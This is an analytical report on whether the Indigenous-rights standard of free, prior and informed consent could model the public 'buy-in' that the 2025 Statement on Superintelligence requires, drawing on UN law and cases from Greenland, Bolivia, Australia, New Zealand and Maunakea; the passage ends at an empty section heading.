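# Minority protection and majority approval in consent to advanced AI

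## The two kinds of consent being compared

Consent to a decision that binds a whole society can mean that most members accept it, or that a particular group within the society agrees to it through its own institutions. Indigenous peoples have a recognised standard for group consent, known as free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), under which a state should seek a people's agreement before going ahead with a law or project that affects them. For advanced AI, the best-known demand sounds more like majority consent. In October 2025, a coalition of scientists and public figures called for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to last at least until there is "strong public buy-in".

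Could FPIC serve as a model for that public consent? If a majority accepted superintelligence, would the people who still objected need their own right to consent?

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute organised the coalition and launched the text on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology.

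The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public gives its "strong" buy-in. Both conditions must be met, so scientific consensus or public support alone would not be enough to lift the ban.

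A paragraph of context above that sentence describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at most tasks but failed badly at a few would count as superintelligence under the release but not under the Statement. This report uses the Statement's wording because that is what people signed.

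The signatories are an unusual mix, and the institute advertised them as one. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; Prince Harry; several evangelical leaders; and a papal adviser on AI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also signed, reported 32,214 names in the first days. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number above 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute has listed 71,390 on the Statement's website, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Because signatories choose themselves, the length of the list doesn't measure public opinion.

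Supporters have said more about the safety condition than about the public one. The opening of Bloomberg Law's report mentions only safety. Russell, whom Hardin quotes, called the text "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Bengio is an exception, since he wanted the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". But he did not explain how the public would exercise that say, and neither does the Statement. It does not specify whether the public is one country's or the world's, what share of it must agree, or how to find out what it wants.

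Critics were quick to attack the vagueness. On Mowshowitz's account, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any version concrete enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a campaign text, but it leaves the public condition nearly undefined. Readers usually take the condition to require majority approval, meaning acceptance by more than half of a defined population, or by some larger fixed share (a supermajority). The institute encouraged this reading by publishing a US opinion poll alongside the launch.

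### Free, prior and informed consent

FPIC is a response to a history of conquest and dispossession. Its best-known source is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (General Assembly of the United Nations, 2007), adopted on 13 September 2007.

The right belongs to a people, which here means a group with a collective right of self-determination, or the right to decide its own political status and development. Article 3 of the Declaration recognises the right of self-determination for Indigenous peoples. A minority is a smaller group within another people. Its members have rights too, but the group has no comparable claim to decide its own political future. The two are easy to confuse because an Indigenous people is usually small as well. On the face of it, people who dissent from superintelligence look like a minority.

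Article 19 of the Declaration requires states to "consult and cooperate in good faith" with the Indigenous peoples concerned, through those peoples' "own representative institutions". The aim is to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before the state adopts or carries out "legislative or administrative measures that may affect them". Article 32(2) puts much the same duty on states before they approve any project affecting Indigenous peoples' "lands or territories and other resources", especially projects that exploit minerals or water.

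Both articles require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers have argued for years about what follows if consent is not given. Article 10, by contrast, forbids states to relocate an Indigenous people from its land without that people's free, prior and informed consent.

The Declaration does not define "free", "prior", "informed" or "consent". *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, discusses each word in turn.

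"Free" excludes coercion, intimidation and manipulation. The Expert Mechanism also takes it to cover control of the process, so the people chooses its representatives, helps set the timetable and place, and should not feel compelled to take part or continue.

"Prior" means before any other decision that lets the proposal proceed. Consultation should begin at the design stage, before the plans are finished, and the people needs time to understand the information and decide in its own way.

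For consent to be informed, the information has to be accurate, clear and in a language the people understands. It should cover the size, pace, scope and reversibility of the project, the reasons for it, the areas it would affect, every potential harm and any sharing of benefits. The people's institutions should also have the money and expertise to deal with technical questions. Reversibility is also a concern with superintelligence, which many of the Statement's signatories fear because it may allow no second attempt.

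"Consent" requires the people to state its agreement explicitly, usually in writing, before the matter is settled and after a process that was free, prior and informed. The agreement has to cover each phase of the project, with agreed points for review and renewal. The Indigenous Peoples Caucus (2025) told a UN forum on business and human rights that "FPIC without the power to withhold consent is not FPIC." The people may therefore refuse because it judges the proposal bad for it, finds the process defective, or distrusts the government that is asking.

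That is still not quite a claim to a veto, which is the power to stop a decision without being overridden. Someone can believe that a refusal should nearly always stop a project and still allow exceptions. The Expert Mechanism considers the argument over the word "veto" a distraction that undermines FPIC.

FPIC belongs to a people as a body, and according to the Expert Mechanism no individual member can hold or exercise it. A woman who opposes a mine that her people has properly accepted may have other legal rights against it, but she has no FPIC claim of her own. This is an obstacle to extending FPIC to individual conscientious objectors to AI.

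The standard is still developing. In June 2026 the UN Human Rights Council (2026) had before it new guidance on FPIC in business activities. The FSC Indigenous Foundation's *New UN Guidance Strengthens the Implementation of Free, Prior and Informed Consent* describes the guidance as covering the entire life of a project.

The Statement requires public buy-in before the ban ends, which fully matches the "prior" element. Its demand for scientific consensus might supply some of the information needed for "informed" consent. The Statement includes nothing that corresponds to "free" and doesn't identify a body that could give or withhold consent.

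### A dam and a valley

Suppose a country of ten million voters holds a referendum on a large dam. Six million vote for it and four million against. The reservoir would flood a valley where an Indigenous people with 5,000 voters lives, and all 5,000 vote no. Their assembly, following its own procedures, has refused the project. Article 32 is meant for cases like this, and it specifically mentions projects that exploit water.

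The dam goes ahead under majority approval, with 60 per cent in favour. The valley's votes count as much as anyone else's, but they don't change the outcome. If all 5,000 had switched to yes, the result would have been 60.05 per cent.

Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), the dam does not go ahead. It affects the people's land and water, so article 32 required the state to seek consent from the valley's own institutions before approving it. The water would also force the inhabitants to leave, so the stricter rule of article 10 applies, which forbids relocating them without their consent. The assembly refused, and six million votes from the rest of the country cannot replace its consent, because those voters were never entitled to speak for the valley.

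A higher threshold would not reliably help. This dam would fail under a two-thirds rule, but because of the 3,995,000 opponents who live elsewhere. If national support rose to 90 per cent, the dam would pass under the same rule despite the same refusal. A supermajority rule protects minorities large enough to block a vote, wherever their members live, while FPIC protects a particular people, however small.

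FPIC is compatible with majority voting. The valley's assembly might decide by majority, by consensus, or on the word of its elders, and article 18 leaves the procedure to the people concerned. The two standards differ on who makes the decision, but a state could consistently require both a national majority and the valley's consent. If the country had voted the dam down, a yes from the valley would not have obliged anyone to build it. The same is true of superintelligence, at least on paper. The signatories made public buy-in one of two conditions, and their text doesn't rule out a third.

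The dam is an easy case, though, because the harm has a boundary that anyone can draw on a map, and the people inside it already have an assembly. With superintelligence, it is much less clear who would be harmed.

### Whether anyone has proposed it

Nobody appears to have proposed FPIC as the model for a society's consent to superintelligence, or to advanced AI in general, though a few writers come close.

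The closest is Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, in TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* Green begins with a self-driving car that hits a bystander. The driver signed forms when buying the car, but the bystander agreed to nothing. He argues that the public should have some way to consent to risky technology, an idea he traces back more than a decade in the engineering ethics literature. His models are contracts, medical consent forms and software licences. He thinks it would be "incredibly impractical" to give everyone in the United States a detailed form, says elected officials are supposed to look after the public's interests, and ends by calling for a society-wide conversation. He does not mention Indigenous peoples or FPIC, or suggest a vote, a threshold, or a right of refusal for any group within society.

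*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) comes closer to community consent. It cites the Nagoya Protocol and India's 2013 land acquisition law as precedents for public participation. The Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, has rules on the prior informed consent of Indigenous and local communities when outsiders want their traditional knowledge. Under the Indian law, the state needs the consent of the village assembly to take land in a Scheduled Area, a region with special constitutional protection for tribal communities. To take land for a private company's public-purpose project, it needs the consent of 80 per cent of the affected families. The 80 per cent rule combines the two kinds of consent, because it sets a numerical threshold, as a referendum does, but counts only those who stand to lose their land. The paper cites these rules as examples of participatory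 governance, which is a looser idea than a rule on whether a society may build superintelligence.

FPIC itself often comes up in discussions of AI, but there it means Indigenous peoples' own consent. In *Panel Discussion on rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus protests that others are already scraping Indigenous languages, oral histories and faces without FPIC. At the same session in Geneva, according to the United Nations transcript, a member of the executive council of Norway's Sami Parliament asked for FPIC throughout the life of AI systems and said that data centres and the mining that supplies them were putting pressure on Sami land. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) applies FPIC to digitising Indigenous data.

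Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, two researchers identified as the authors in the United Nations University's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026), write in the UN Chronicle (2026) that AI policies "should be grounded in free, prior and informed consent" (FPIC). Their subject throughout is the authority of Indigenous peoples over their own data, languages and knowledge, though the quotation alone might seem to mean everyone's consent and so could be mistaken for the missing proposal. Dialogue Earth defines FPIC slightly more broadly, as letting people accept or refuse projects that may affect them, and calls Indigenous peoples FPIC's "main and original focus". Its recommendations also concern AI decisions that affect Indigenous peoples.

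This report tests the comparison as an analogy, and none of these writers has endorsed it. Green wants a whole society to consent but gives no group within it the power to refuse. The Indigenous advocates claim that power for their own peoples, over what is done to them.

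## What Indigenous consent protects, and against whom

In the dam example, the valley's refusal counts for far more than its 5,000 votes. Lawyers and Indigenous leaders have defended that result on different grounds. Some say ordinary politics shuts Indigenous peoples out. Others say a people has the right to govern itself, so an outside majority has no authority over it, however fair the vote. Still others say a people stands to lose its land and the culture that depends on it.

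In most disputes over FPIC, these reasons all favour the same side, and writers tend to treat them as one. When Indigenous people are the majority, the reasons no longer all favour the same side. The same would be true if someone tried to extend FPIC to a new group, such as people who object to superintelligence, because one of the reasons might apply to that group without the others.

### Consent as a remedy for exclusion

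As UN Special Rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, the legal scholar James Anaya reported to the Human Rights Council on the duty to consult. In *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples*, Anaya (2009) thinks states should normally make decisions through democratic processes that represent the whole public. He wants separate procedures where a decision affects interests particular to Indigenous peoples, partly because normal processes "usually do not work adequately" for peoples who are "typically marginalized in the political sphere".

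The 2018 study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples describes how the exclusion happens. Prejudice, poor schooling and trouble getting citizenship or identity papers keep people out of public life, and many take no part in elections. States have also ignored or abolished the institutions through which Indigenous peoples used to make their own decisions. The study traces this to doctrines of conquest, which treated Indigenous peoples as inferior and unable to own land or decide their own futures. On this account, FPIC is an anti-discrimination measure. In 1997 the UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination told states to take no decision directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights and interests without their informed consent.

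The exclusion account is attractive because people who believe in majority rule can accept it with little change to their views. They already think everyone should get a fair hearing before the vote, and FPIC provides that hearing where elections have failed to. The account also explains FPIC's practical requirements, such as money for technical advice and documents in the people's own language.

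A people can be marginalised because it is kept out of politics, or because it participates fully but is too small to win. Suppose a dam is proposed in an Indigenous people's valley, where everyone is registered to vote and has an excellent member of parliament. The country still approves the dam by two million votes. If free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) exists only to remedy exclusion, the valley's people would lose its protection as they became full citizens. Anaya avoids this result because he also bases FPIC on the distinctive character of Indigenous interests.

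Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) can also be unfair to vulnerable people who aren't Indigenous. Fontana and Grugel (2016), in *The Politics of Indigenous Participation Through 'Free Prior and Informed Consent'*, draw on about 30 interviews in Bolivia with Indigenous and peasant leaders, officials and aid workers. They accept that a democracy can justify giving excluded groups a stronger voice, but think this argument requires Indigenous groups to be uniquely vulnerable, which they doubt is true in Latin America. A poor village of non-Indigenous farmers might be threatened by the same dam as an Indigenous village and have just as little power in the capital, but it would not have the right to consent under FPIC.

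### Consent as an agreement between peoples

Anaya writes that the duty to consult, beyond its role as a remedy, derives "more fundamentally" from self-determination and from related principles of democracy, which oppose "government by imposition".

The Expert Mechanism takes the same view and supports it with history. It argues that Indigenous peoples have always had the power to make binding agreements with other polities, and that states signed treaties with them for several hundred years. Two of its examples are the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, between the United States and the Sioux, and Treaty No. 6 of 1876, between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations. Both texts refer to consent. States often broke such treaties, but by signing them they had recognised Indigenous peoples as parties able to make agreements. The Expert Mechanism therefore denies that the Declaration created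 new rights. It sees FPIC as a way to put into practice the right that colonised nations claimed in the twentieth century to decide for themselves and control their own resources.

The self-determination account makes population size irrelevant. Nobody would settle a treaty between Germany and Luxembourg by pooling the two electorates. The account gives the valley's inhabitants a right to consent that the village of farmers lacks, because the inhabitants are a separate people, while the farmers belong to the people whose government is making the decision.

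Some Indigenous peoples require consent even for projects meant to help them, which is hard to explain unless consent also protects their right to decide for themselves. At the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues in 2025, Hernán Eloy Malaver Santi, the president of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku in Ecuador, told High Country News that his community's consent rules cover housing and health programmes as well as mining and timber. A clinic does not threaten the Sarayaku, but they want to decide whether to have one.

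The account has two problems. It depends heavily on who counts as a people, and it seems to imply a stronger right than most UN officials accept. Either of two equal polities could refuse a deal, but Anaya denies that FPIC gives Indigenous peoples a general veto.

### Consent as protection for land and culture

The remaining account starts from the harm. Barelli (2012), in *Free, Prior and Informed Consent in the Aftermath of the UN Declaration*, argues that Indigenous peoples are characterised chiefly by their attachment to ancestral land, so protecting their existence requires protecting that attachment. If a state could approve any project on that land, however it affected the people living there, Indigenous rights as a whole would lose their purpose.

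The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has done the most to turn this idea into law. In 2001, in a case the Awas Tingni community brought against Nicaragua, the court interpreted the general right to property in the American Convention on Human Rights as covering land that a community holds collectively. It described the tie to the land as the basis of Indigenous peoples' cultures, spiritual life and economic survival. In 2007, the court held that Suriname must obtain the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

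That limit to large projects with major effects is good evidence for the survival account. Anaya says that the importance of consent varies with what is at stake. A significant, direct impact on a people's lives or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without consent, and the Declaration requires consent outright for relocating a people or dumping toxic waste on its land. The size of the damage obviously matters if the point of consent is to prevent a people's destruction, but it is not obvious why it should matter so much if the whole point is self-government.

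The survival account requires someone to judge whether a culture is at risk, and outsiders often do so with a fixed picture of what an Indigenous culture looks like. Fontana and Grugel complain that FPIC encourages people to see Indigenous communities as naturally traditional and uninterested in markets. The Guaraní in Bolivia don't fit that picture, because they regard company payments as essential for welfare and schooling, since in their view the state has never looked after them. A people that has moved to the city, or wants a mine and a share of the profits, has a weaker claim under the survival account, though its right to govern itself hasn't changed.

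Few practitioners hold just one of these views. Albert Barume, the current Special Rapporteur, drew on both the survival and self-determination accounts in his remarks to the 2025 forum. He said FPIC is like "putting a fence around substantive rights" such as land and water, and he described the underlying injustice as other people deciding things for Indigenous peoples. The Expert Mechanism lists control of land, cultural integrity and the imbalance of power with the state as rationales for FPIC, without ranking them.

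### Where Indigenous people are the majority

Greenland has about 56,600 inhabitants, nearly 90 per cent of them Inuit. It belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, but since 2009 its own parliament and government have controlled most internal matters. Danish law recognises Greenland's population as a people with the right of self-determination.

The accounts still largely agree that Denmark should seek Greenland's consent. Greenlanders elect only two members of the Danish parliament, and they are a separate people with their own institutions. In an *End of Mission Statement* in February 2023, the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples encouraged Denmark to keep seeking Greenland's consent on all matters concerning it, including those that Denmark still governs. The survival account alone would not support seeking consent on every such matter, since some have little to do with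 land or culture.

Some of the disagreement is within Greenland. *Visit to Denmark and Greenland* (Calí Tzay, 2023), the full report by the same Special Rapporteur, praises Greenland as an inspiring example of self-determination but criticises its government. People told the Rapporteur that the authorities approved hotels and a new airport plan for Nuuk, the capital, without the consent of the Inuit communities affected. One municipality gave a tourism company a concession in traditional fishing areas, and operators then kept Inuit families off the land. He argued that self-government does not cancel the rights of Inuit who live by hunting, fishing and farming, or of those in remote settlements with their own institutions.

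Greenland's government rejected this in *Comments from Denmark and Greenland to the report of the Special Rapporteur* (2023). It said that its public hearings don't distinguish between Inuit and others, but that they consult Inuit fully because Inuit are the majority. It also said that the airport plan had started with the municipality and gone through long democratic debate, and that FPIC is meant for places where Indigenous peoples are "not in democratic control of the decisions affecting them". It saw a contradiction in being told to respect Indigenous rights in its uranium mining policy, when an Indigenous people had elected the government that made the policy.

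This is a strong reply to the exclusion account, because hunters in Greenland can vote and the people they elect are mostly Inuit. Calí Tzay could answer that a small settlement can be shut out of politics in Nuuk, much as Greenlanders were once shut out of politics in Copenhagen, and he does criticise the government for centralising decisions.

This is a weak reply to the survival account, because a mine that poisons a fjord does the same damage to the people who fish there whether the minister who approved it is Danish or Inuit.

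Under the self-determination account, what counts as consent in Greenland depends on how many peoples live there. The government says there is one, speaking a language with three main dialects. Calí Tzay counts three Inuit groups, including the Inughuit of the far north. Denmark forced the Inughuit from their homes in 1953, with three days' notice, after the construction of an American air base. Denmark's Supreme Court later awarded them compensation but did not recognise them as a distinct people. A committee of the International Labour Organization also found no basis for treating the relocated community as a people separate from other Greenlanders. If the committee is right, the Inughuit have already consented to whatever Greenland's parliament properly decides, but if Calí Tzay is right, they are in the same position as the valley.

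Bolivia is a less clear example, partly because it may no longer have an Indigenous majority. In *Shifting Indigenous Identity in Bolivia* (2026), the anthropologist Carwil Bjork-James reports that 64 per cent of Bolivians identified with an Indigenous people in the 2001 census and 37.8 per cent in the 2024 census. An independent survey in 2023 still found 54 per cent, counting Afro-Bolivians. Bjork-James used to suspect that much of the decline was a reaction to a politically charged census in 2012, but he now believes that the decline is real and lasting.

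Even an undisputed Indigenous majority did not protect every Indigenous people in Bolivia. In 2011 the government of Evo Morales, who is himself Aymara, announced a road through the Isiboro Sécure National Park and Indigenous Territory (TIPNIS). Lowland peoples marched on La Paz to stop it. Unions of peasant and coca-growing settlers wanted the road because it would open up farmland. Most of these settlers were Aymara and Quechua, the country's two largest Indigenous peoples. The government held a consultation, and the result favoured the road. According to Fontana and Grugel, the communities that had demanded the consultation felt betrayed and refused to take part, and an assessment led by the Catholic Church questioned the outcome.

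Both sides were Indigenous, and so was the president, so the category "Indigenous people" was too broad to identify who had power. The lowland peoples were outsiders in a state run by other Indigenous people. Under the self-determination account, an Aymara president has no more authority to consent for them than a Spanish-speaking one would.

The dispute then moved to a national law on consultation. The government's first draft gave FPIC to Indigenous nations with collectively owned territories and offered peasant unions a weaker form of public consultation. The unions objected that a road through a peasant community affects it just as much. Indigenous organisations answered that peasants lacked the necessary continuity with the peoples who lived there before colonisation. The unions won a place in the draft, largely because the 2009 constitution already grouped Indigenous and peasant communities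 together. Fontana and Grugel conclude that FPIC magnified these conflicts but did not create them. People had good reason to fight over identity because it brought access to land and money.

### Why many advocates reject the word "minority"

The simplest objection to calling Indigenous peoples minorities is that in some places, such as Greenland, they are the majority. Many advocates would object to the term even where Indigenous peoples are outnumbered.

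Under international law, only a people has the right of self-determination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives members of minorities narrower protection, covering their culture, religion and language. A group that accepts the label of minority concedes that the state's whole population should decide, and asks only that it take the group's interests into account. The UN was slow to distinguish peoples from minorities. Barelli notes that the first draft of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples came from a working group under a sub-commission for the "Protection of Minorities". Indigenous negotiators kept the Declaration's article on self-determination after years of defending it against hostile states.

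Being outnumbered is often part of Indigenous peoples' historical grievance. Hawaii was an independent kingdom until 1893, when a group of businessmen overthrew its queen with the help of American forces. Anyone who tells Native Hawaiians that they are a minority of the state's voters is assuming that the state's electorate is the right one to decide, which many Native Hawaiians dispute.

Indigenous litigants use minority law when it helps. Ángela Poma Poma, an Aymara farmer, saw her pastures dry out after Peru diverted the water. In 2009 she won her case before the UN Human Rights Committee under the article on minorities in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The committee held that her community's participation in such decisions had to be effective.

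### Australia's Voice referendum

On 14 October 2023 Australians voted on whether to add an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice to the constitution. The Voice would have advised parliament and the government on matters affecting Indigenous people, but it could not have blocked their decisions. The proposal came out of 13 regional dialogues and a national Indigenous convention in 2017. The Expert Mechanism cites this process in its discussion of informed consent.

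Australia voted No to the Voice by 60.1 per cent to 39.9, with a No majority in all six states. Indigenous people are about 3.8 per cent of the population, and most of them seem to have wanted the Voice. Early in 2023 Ipsos found 80 per cent support in a sample of 300 Indigenous people, and YouGov found 83 per cent among 738. Those polls predate most of the campaign, and support may have fallen. Still, mobile polling stations in the remote Northern Territory, where most voters are Aboriginal, recorded a Yes vote of roughly three-quarters.

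Indigenous politicians and lawyers led both campaigns. Megan Davis and Noel Pearson, two of the proposal's architects, argued for Yes. Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, a Warlpiri senator, argued that the Voice would divide Australians by race. Lidia Thorpe, a senator of Gunnai, Gunditjmara and Djab Wurrung descent, also opposed it, but because she wanted a treaty and saw an advisory body as powerless.

The result supports the half of the exclusion account that concerns numbers. After the 2022 election, Indigenous people held nearly 5 per cent of the seats in the federal parliament, more than their share of the population, but this gave them no way to win a national vote. Thorpe's objection belongs to the self-determination account, because an advisory body is subordinate to the government it advises, whereas a treaty requires the agreement of two parties. The survival account had little relevance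 because no particular land was at stake.

The majority, though, declined an Indigenous request rather than overriding an Indigenous refusal. FPIC protects a people against what others want to do to it, but does not by itself oblige the rest of the country to create a new institution.

### New Zealand's Treaty Principles Bill

New Zealand came closer to holding a majority vote on the terms of an agreement with an Indigenous people. Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. No statute fixes its meaning, and courts and officials have worked out its "principles" over decades. In 2024 David Seymour, the leader of the small ACT party, introduced a bill to define them. Where Māori rights under the Treaty differed from everyone else's, the bill would have recognised them only if they were part of a Treaty settlement. The bill would have taken effect if voters approved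 it in a referendum.

Māori are about 18 per cent of the population. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty, found that the government had developed the policy without properly engaging with Māori. Police estimated that about 42,000 people were in the protest march when it reached parliament in November 2024. In a 1News-Verian poll of the public the next month, 23 per cent supported the bill, 36 per cent opposed it and 39 per cent said they didn't know enough about it. Parliament received more than 300,000 written submissions, and 90 per cent opposed the bill, but the people who wrote them were self-selected. On 10 April 2025 parliament voted the bill down by 112 to 11.

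Seymour is Māori too, of Ngāpuhi descent, and he argued that every citizen should have the same rights and a say in what the Treaty means. Te Pāti Māori, a party founded to represent Māori, opposed the bill throughout. Winston Peters, the Māori leader of another governing party, also voted against it.

This is almost purely the self-determination account. If the Treaty is an agreement between two parties, one party cannot rewrite it by holding a vote in which it makes up more than four-fifths of the voters. Seymour's case depends on treating the Treaty instead as part of a single people's constitution.

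The exclusion account fits this case less well, because an ordinary elected parliament with a large non-Māori majority rejected the bill. That may be less reassuring than it looks, since the other governing parties had promised ACT their support only as far as the first vote, and a different coalition deal could have produced a referendum. But it shows that a majority's representatives can sometimes protect an Indigenous people without giving it a separate power of consent.

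### The telescope on Maunakea

Maunakea, a dormant volcano on the island of Hawaii, is one of the world's best sites for astronomy and one of the most sacred places in Hawaiian culture. It already has 13 telescope complexes, and a scientific consortium wants to add the Thirty Meter Telescope. Protesters blocked construction in 2015 and in 2019, when police arrested 33 people, many of them elders.

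Kahanamoku, Alegado and colleagues (2020), in *A Native Hawaiian-led summary of the current impact of constructing the Thirty Meter Telescope*, compare two polls of Native Hawaiians. Support for the telescope fell from 72 per cent in March 2018 to 27 per cent in September 2019. The first poll reached only 78 Native Hawaiians and the second, by the paper's count, 400. Small samples can't explain a 45-point drop, since even a poll of 78 people has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

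The 2018 poll found 77 per cent of all Hawaii voters in favour, so Native Hawaiians and voters as a whole hardly differed at that point. In the summer of 2019, a poll by the news site Civil Beat still found 64 per cent of all voters in favour. The arrests came between the two polls of Native Hawaiians, and the paper, written mostly by Native Hawaiian or Indigenous scientists, describes how the sight of elders on the front line galvanised the movement.

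They also acknowledge that Native Hawaiians disagree about the telescope. Some support Imua TMT, a group that hopes the telescope will bring jobs and education. The protesters, who call themselves protectors, see the telescope as one more desecration of the mountain and doubt the project's promises.

Of the three cases, this one best supports the survival account, because the objection concerns a particular place and in Hawaiian tradition the mountain is an ancestor. The self-determination account also applies, because the state took over the kingdom's lands and astronomy has benefited from the takeover. But that account is hard to apply in practice, because Native Hawaiians have no government that the United States recognises in the way it recognises tribal nations, and so no assembly like the valley's to give or refuse consent.

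Both sides have used polls to fill the gap, but polls are a poor substitute. If FPIC belongs to a people acting through its own institutions, then 72 per cent support in 2018 was not consent, and 27 per cent in 2019 was not a formal refusal. Kahanamoku and colleagues treat the lack of broad agreement as enough to show that consent is missing, which seems right because FPIC requires the builder to obtain consent. They want construction to stop until Native Hawaiian "cultural knowledge holders" agree to it, but they don't say who would choose these people or what should happen if most Native Hawaiians disagreed with them.

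## Whether an Indigenous people can refuse a project

If Native Hawaiians had a recognised assembly and it refused the telescope on Maunakea, lawyers would disagree about whether construction had to stop. Anyone who wants to apply free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to superintelligence has to address this disagreement first, because the principle can't have more authority there than it has for Indigenous peoples.

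### The four votes against the Declaration

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples*. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which all began as British settler colonies, voted against. Three of them told the Assembly that requiring consent could let a small group overrule an elected government.

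Their reasons are in the official record of the UN General Assembly. Australia would not accept a right for one subgroup to "veto legitimate decisions of a democratic and representative Government". Canada's delegate called a complete veto for a particular group "fundamentally incompatible with Canada's parliamentary system". New Zealand's delegate complained that articles 19 and 32 implied "different classes of citizenship", and pointed out that 17 per cent of the country's members of parliament identified as Māori, compared with 15 per cent of the population. Those figures are a serious challenge to anyone who defends FPIC purely as a remedy for exclusion.

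The American delegate complained that the text was confusing and that states had never had a chance to negotiate it together. He didn't mention a veto, and he referred the Assembly to a separate paper for his government's views on the main provisions.

The objectors read the Declaration more strictly than its wording requires. Under Article 19, states must consult "in order to obtain" consent. The Australian speech described this as a rule that states "shall obtain" consent, and the Canadian speech described it as a rule that the state cannot act without consent.

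All four countries had endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2010. The United States was the last, as UN News' *United States' backing for indigenous rights treaty hailed at UN* (2010) reported, but it did not accept a veto. The U.S. government's *Announcement of U.S. Support for the United Nations Declaration* interprets FPIC as a call for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, "but not necessarily the agreement of those leaders". It promises to aim for agreement where possible, and notes that some American laws already require a tribe's agreement before the government can act.

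Canada came to support the Declaration in stages, which its Federal Court described in a 2025 judgment. In November 2010 the government endorsed the Declaration in a manner "fully consistent with Canada's Constitution and laws". In 2016 it dropped that condition and declared full support. In 2021 Parliament passed an act committing the government to make federal law consistent with the Declaration. Canadian judges have been arguing about the act's effect ever since.

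### When consultation has to end in consent

Anaya's 2009 report is the standard source for the modest reading, in which consent is the aim of consultation but a people has no general veto. Anaya still wants states to negotiate towards an arrangement both sides can accept before they decide anything, and he hopes that neither side will impose its will on the other. He criticises states that consult only about land they have already recognised as Indigenous. But he says that Indigenous peoples have no right to "unilaterally impose their will on States" that are acting legitimately and faithfully in the public interest.

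The Indian Law Resource Center, a legal advocacy organisation for Indigenous peoples, agrees with governments that FPIC under the Declaration gives no right of veto. It describes FPIC as a process that states must follow, or conditions they must meet, rather than a substantive right like self-determination.

Negotiations sometimes fail, and then one side does get its way, despite Anaya's hope. If the state builds the dam, the valley's people lose their homes. The rest of the country loses out if the dam isn't built, but it keeps the electricity supply it had before, so nobody is forced to live differently. Anaya partly admits this. He thinks the presumption against acting without consent can "harden into a prohibition" in some contexts, so for a large dam his position is close to a right to refuse.

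The Declaration itself requires consent in two situations, relocation and the storage or disposal of hazardous waste (article 29). In 2007, the Inter-American Court's judgment in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* added large projects. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery on Suriname's plantations, and the court gave them the protection it gives Indigenous peoples because they too have a distinct culture tied to their territory.

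The court required Suriname to consult the Saramaka people early about any development or investment plan in their territory, rather than waiting until it needed their approval. The consultation had to follow the people's own customs and aim for an agreement. For a large project, Suriname also had to obtain their consent.

The judges explained the second duty by quoting Rodolfo Stavenhagen, Anaya's predecessor as Special Rapporteur. Stavenhagen had warned that large projects bring "profound social and economic changes" which the authorities promoting them often fail to understand, much less foresee. He listed eviction, pollution, the loss of resources a people needs to survive, and sometimes violence. His argument depends partly on the officials' ignorance, because a government that doesn't know what a project will do to people is badly placed to decide for them that the risk is acceptable.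 Most of the law in this area concerns land, but this reasoning could apply to a new technology too.

Other courts have ruled differently. According to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent for displacement, toxic waste, and anything that puts a people's existence at risk. The Supreme Court of Belize held that the government broke the law by granting concessions without first obtaining consent. In Norway, the Supreme Court ruled against a Sami reindeer herder and cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support, although the Sami Parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that rulings like this will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part at all. The worry is reasonable, because if participation counts in the state's favour even when a people objects, that people may do better to stay away.

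Many Indigenous advocates, including the Indigenous Peoples Caucus, claim a full right to refuse projects of any size. The Expert Mechanism gives this claim some support, because it interprets self-determination as including the freedom to accept or refuse plans and proposals.

Some Indigenous peoples, mostly in the Amazon, live in voluntary isolation. The Expert Mechanism says that their avoidance of outsiders can itself express a lack of consent, and that states should respect it and protect their territory. Nobody can consult these peoples, and trying to would violate their right to FPIC. So, at least in their case, FPIC must be more than a right to be consulted.

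### The argument over the word "veto"

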